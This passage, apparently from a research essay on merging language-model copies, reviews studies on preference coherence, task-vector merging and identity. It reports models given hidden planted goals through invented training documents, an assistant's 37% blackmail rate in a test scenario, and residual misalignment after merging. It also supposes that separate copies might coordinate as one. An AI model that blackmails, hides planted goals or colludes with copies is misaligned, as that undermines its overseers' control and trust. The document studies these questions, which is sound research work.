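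Numerical answers may be less coherent than choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be willing to pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. No single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. But the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the result is only weak evidence about their own.

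The most direct challenge concerns whether the preferences motivate anything. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first confirmed that seven models ranked outcomes coherently, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of choices not used in the fitting. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as competitions, where winning would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Judges who did not know which was which preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work written after an explicit appeal for effort won 76.8% of comparisons, so the models were able to do better.

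This shows that a coherent ranking need not act as an incentive, but the ranking may still affect behaviour. A model might try as hard as usual for any cause and still let its preferences guide its advice. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work that found such an effect on advice about donations. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from choices under uncertainty describe a model's later actions substantially better than its stated preferences do. A test of a merged model should therefore include actions as well as questions.

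### Coherence before and after a merge

No published experiment appears to have merged two copies with conflicting values and measured the coherence of the result. The closest is in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* by Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), who wanted to give finished assistants new beliefs and behaviours, such as a hidden concern for animal welfare. They trained an assistant's pretrained ancestor on invented documents, then added the resulting task vector to the assistant. This is task arithmetic with both vectors at full strength. For comparison, they also trained the assistant directly on the documents.

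They measured how decisive the models' preferences were, using the fitted probabilities P from the method of Mazeika and colleagues. The score is the average of |2P − 1| over pairs of outcomes, multiplied by 100. A model that splits 50–50 on every pair scores 0, and one that splits 90–10 on every pair scores 80.

| Assistant | Before | After the merge | After direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 65.3 | 44.5 | 33.4 |
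| Llama-3.3-70B | 84.8 | 73.3 | 41.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 63.4 | 56.8 |
| OLMo-3-32B | 61.3 | 63.4 | 31.9 to 44.2 |

(The range for OLMo covers adapters trained at three stages of the assistant's development.) Merging weakened preferences in three of the four models, but always less than direct training did. The same was true of the models' factual accuracy. On Qwen, the gap between the probability the model assigned to real things existing and the probability it assigned to invented things existing fell from 87 percentage points to 70 after merging, and to 31 after direct training.

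Better behaviour can come with weaker preferences. When Nutter and colleagues added the changes from training on documents about good values to a 120-billion-parameter assistant, its rate of blackmail in a test scenario fell from 37% to 1.2%. Its decisiveness also fell, from 62 to 54.

This score measures only a small part of coherence. The fitted utilities cannot contain a cycle, so a model that acquired cyclic preferences might just look less decisive. A lower score could also mean that a model had become indifferent between things it once ranked, which is not incoherent. Only one of the two task vectors came from the invented documents, while the other came from the assistant's general training. Combining several such updates remains future work.

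Researchers could train two copies of a model to rank the same outcomes in opposite orders, then merge them. They could test how often the merged model's preferences form a cycle (A over B, B over C, but C over A), how often rewording a question changes its answer, and how often its actions contradict its stated ranking. Running the same tests on the two copies and on a single model trained on both sets of data would distinguish incoherence caused by merging from incoherence that any compromise between the rankings would cause.

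### Whose values they would be

Even a coherent result might not be what either copy would have wanted. Sotala and Valpola discuss this possibility for human minds in *Coalescing Minds* (2012). They imagine artificially connecting brains, or software emulations of brains, until each mind can consciously use the other's memories. Two minds might merge to promote communism and then discover that one wants Leninism and the other Maoism. Even minds that agree on essentials might develop new preferences that nobody could have predicted.

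They also describe merging as a trade. A mind devoted to Finland's economic interests might join one devoted to Sweden's, with both goals surviving in the combined mind. Neither could later betray the other, as ordinary allies can. Averaging weights doesn't guarantee that both goals survive. It can weaken them until neither affects behaviour, much as an equal merge with a benign partner left about 1% of one copy's broad misalignment. Later training could also erode one of the goals.

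Sotala and Valpola leave open whether memories can be transferred without values. If this is possible, minds could share nearly everything they know and differ only in their ultimate goals. This would suit Sutton's proposal, but a task vector carries a copy's knowledge and goals together.

Theories of personal identity differ on who a merged mind would be. Suppose Albert and Bob become "Albob", who remembers both lives. On some theories, Albob is both of them. On others, two people cannot both be the same person as one later individual, so Albob is someone new and the originals are gone. An AI's developer can keep the ancestor and every copy on file, so a merge need not end any of them.

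Some AI researchers doubt that an AI is a single individual. They compare it to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks in Utah that grow from one root system. Whether Pando is one organism or thousands depends on why someone is asking. With a language model, the individual could be the weights, a single conversation, or a character the weights can produce, which may appear in many conversations at once. Separately trained copies might act as one without merging if each predicts that the others will behave as it does.

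The stable rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found suggest that a model's usual character is consistent enough to study, but the same weights can produce other characters with different preferences. A merge changes the weights that produce all of these characters, so it could make the usual assistant more coherent while changing the other characters in ways that a test of the assistant would miss.
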